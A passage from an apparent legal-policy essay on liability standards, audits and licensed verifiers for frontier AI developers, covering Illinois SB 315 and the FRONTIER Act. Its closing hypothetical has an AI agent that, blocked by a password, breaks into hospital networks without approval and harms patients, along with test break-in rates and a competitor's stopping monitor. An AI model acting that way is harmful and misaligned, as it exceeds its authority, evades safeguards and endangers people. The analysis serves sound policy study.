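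The more serious objection is that nobody may know what to measure. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that experts generally regard AI safety benchmarks as contested and elusive. A company can also train its model to do well on a known test, much as Marchant feared that carmakers would design cars to pass tests. Keeping some test conversations secret and replacing them regularly would make this harder, but it would also give the company less notice of what it had to achieve. For now, a standard could combine a few measured limits with a duty to look for dangers the tests miss.

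### Expiry dates and revision after incidents

An expiry date keeps an outdated standard from protecting companies indefinitely. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act used one for a broader purpose. Its rules on transparency and outside audits would have expired after three years, along with its preemption of state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

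That design could have left developers with fewer duties if Congress did nothing. It would be better to let the legal protection expire while the duties stayed in force, so that developers would have to argue for renewing the protection. Developers could fairly object that they need to know the rules when they design a product, rather than learn them when someone sues. A legislature could address this by requiring that each release be judged under the standard in force when it came out, but it would have to treat a substantial update as a new release. Otherwise, a developer could keep an old certificate while replacing most of the model.

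Scheduled revisions can also come too late. ISO's test for edge wear in hip implants came eight years after the ASR recall. The July version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the successor to the Great American AI Act, would have given an outside verifier seven days to report that an earlier favorable finding about a developer no longer held. It would also have allowed the responsible official to order a new assessment after a serious incident, and required that official to review the minimum rules for safety frameworks at least once a year.

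Companies may resist quick revisions because a new precaution looks like an admission that the old standard was inadequate. American evidence rules reduce this worry for a company's own changes, since a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that the company was negligent. *Sappington*, the case about a later ANSI standard, shows that these rules help less when a committee changes its standard.

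### Limits on the legal reward

Replacing immunity with a rebuttable presumption keeps a weak standard from ending a case automatically, but plaintiffs must be able to challenge the standard itself, as in the Texas car case. If they could rebut the presumption only by showing that the company departed from the standard, it would protect companies that followed bad standards almost as well as immunity does. Allowing this challenge does bring back the uncertainty developers wanted to escape, as they object, but only if the plaintiff has evidence that the standard was inadequate.

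A legislature could instead protect conforming companies only from punitive damages, as Connecticut does in data breach cases. Victims would still receive compensation even if the standard was poor. The main weakness is that this may give companies little protection they don't already have, since it fits what courts already do. It would also rule out Weil's plan to use punitive damages against developers that narrowly avoid a catastrophe.

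Any form of protection could exclude risks the company knew about. Courts sometimes do this with punitive damages. Fryc cites *Uniroyal Goodrich v. Ford* (1995) as another case in which a manufacturer met industry standards but knowingly endangered people. An objection from Ramakrishnan's work is that companies have a reason not to look for risks if knowing about them means losing protection. The exclusion should therefore also cover risks the company would have found by running the tests its standard required, so that skipping the tests leaves it no better off than running them and ignoring the results.

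The burden of proving conformity should fall on the company, which has the records. Affirmative defenses already work this way, but under a law like Ohio's cybersecurity statute, the proof may come years after the company made its decisions. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. A legislature could refuse protection to a company that can't produce such records. The cost would fall hardest on small developers, so the law might require less of them if their systems pose less danger.

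### Illinois's annual audits

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires outside audits, Davis Wright Tremaine notes. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have experience working with experts on frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result.

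The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The report must say whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. It must keep the full version while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, so a plaintiff who sues late may still be able to ask for it.

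The act does not limit anyone's existing legal rights, so a good audit gives the developer no special protection in court.

Before the law passed, critics questioned who would be qualified to serve as an auditor. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from being one, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators added qualifications, but TechNet still complained that private actors would make "highly subjective determinations". Other trade groups said the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors or settled methods.

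The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the 2028 start date leaves time to develop them, and that the task is modest because auditors only have to check whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether its safeguards are good enough. This is a fair answer to the charge of subjectivity, but it also lets a developer pass by promising little. The center quotes one such promise, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company could keep by doing nothing.

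### Licensed verifiers

Checking whether a framework is adequate requires much more judgment. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the two tasks to grading an essay, where a professor can quickly see whether a student answered the question but has to work harder to decide whether the argument is sound.

The Great American AI Act would have created licensed "independent verification organizations". According to the sponsors' summary, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, these organizations would check whether a developer followed its framework and "ensure the adequacy of the framework and procedures". The FRONTIER Act of July kept the adequacy review only for the very largest developers.

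Under the July bill, a verifier would first have had to show the Commerce Department how it would measure adequacy, how it would keep its methods current and that it was independent of the AI industry. Once licensed and hired, it would have worked to a tight schedule:

- At least every six months, it would send an assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, which would give the developer no formal opportunity to soften it first.
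- The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the plan was good enough.
- If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

A verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions. It could keep the license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a strong reason to put criticism in writing.

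The bill would have protected verifiers from lawsuits much more than it protected developers. Someone hurt in a catastrophe could have sued the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would have needed clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the rules could not have been guilty of willful misconduct. IAPP's *A view from DC* says the June draft also shielded verifiers. Without such protection, few organizations might accept the work, because missing one danger could expose them to billions of dollars in claims. But German patients can hold a negligent certifier of medical devices liable, whereas under the bill the main penalty for a verifier's ordinary carelessness would have been losing its license.

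The government would also need staff to run the system. One forum post criticizes the FRONTIER Act on this point in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. If that office were too weak to reject bad applicants, a license would mean little. The June draft would have used an existing center at NIST and given it $300 million over three years.

### Who pays the auditor

SB 315 and the July FRONTIER Act both let the developer choose and pay its auditor. They also ban financial interests between the two and fees that depend on the result. Those rules prevent obvious corruption, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please its client. A private certifier can also fail to look hard enough, as TÜV Rheinland did with PIP's breast implants.

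King thinks competition will improve verifiers' work, because no developer wants a verifier known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But the public mainly needs a verifier willing to deliver bad news, which developers may not reward. King relies on the threat of losing a license to counter the pressure to please developers. The July bill would also have required verifiers to disclose their funding and Congress's audit agency to report every year on their independence.

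A simpler solution would be for the government to assign the auditor and bill the developer. Illinois legislation already makes large developers share the cost of administering SB 315, so the state has a way to collect the money. Officials might choose badly, especially while so few organizations can do the audits. To reduce that risk, they could let the developer reject a nominee for a conflict of interest or a clear lack of expertise, but not because it expected the nominee to be strict.

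According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Developers will therefore choose auditors a year before the Illinois requirements begin.

### One accident under three designs

Suppose a hospital supplier uses an AI agent to update software. When a password blocks the agent, it breaks into several hospitals' networks without anyone's approval and disables equipment. The accident kills or seriously injures 120 patients, whose losses come to $240 million. The injured patients and the families of those killed sue the model's developer for negligence.

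Before release, the developer ran the agent through 1,000 simulated jobs, and it broke into a system without permission in three of them. The developer's safety framework allowed release if this happened in less than 1 percent of jobs, so the agent passed. A competitor uses a separate monitor that stops its agents when they try to break in, but this developer does not.

**A self-published protocol with immunity.** This resembles Illinois's failed SB 3444. The developer has to prove that it published its protocol and test results and followed the protocol until release. If it does, the patients can win only by proving that the developer acted intentionally or recklessly. They would point to the three break-ins, and the developer would answer that 0.3 percent was well below its published limit. The developer would probably win. The patients could still sue the supplier, but the supplier might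 not have $240 million.

Under an audited framework with a presumption, the developer has to prove that a qualified auditor examined its handling of this model and found that it followed the framework. The court then presumes that the developer took due care. To overcome the presumption, the patients need evidence that the 1 percent limit was too lax or that a careful developer would have used a monitor. They have a good chance if the auditor checked only adherence, because nobody independent has endorsed the limit, but a harder case if a licensed verifier judged the framework adequate. If the statute excludes known risks, the three break-ins remove the presumption, because the developer knew that its agent sometimes did this.

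Suppose a public body has published a free standard that allows no more than one break-in per 1,000 jobs, and the standard counts only as evidence. The patients can tell the jury that the developer missed it, but they still have to prove that the developer was careless and that a monitor or a safer model would have prevented the accident. They would probably win. If the public standard had also allowed 1 percent, the developer could have cited its compliance, and the patients would have had to rely more on the competitor's monitor.

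| | What the developer must prove | What the patients must prove | Probable winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published protocol with immunity | It published the required documents and followed its protocol | Recklessness or intent, and causation | Developer |
| Audited framework with a presumption | A valid audit covers this model | Carelessness, with evidence that overcomes the presumption, and causation | Patients, if the audit checked only adherence; uncertain if it checked adequacy |
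| Public standard as evidence | Nothing, though it will want to explain why it missed the limit | Carelessness and causation | Patients |

The result could be different if the 1,000 simulated jobs had produced no break-ins. Under the immunity design, the developer would almost certainly win. Under the other two, its position would be much stronger, but the patients could still argue that the developer had tested too little, since an agent that breaks in once in every 1,000 jobs on average would pass a test of that length 37 percent of the time.
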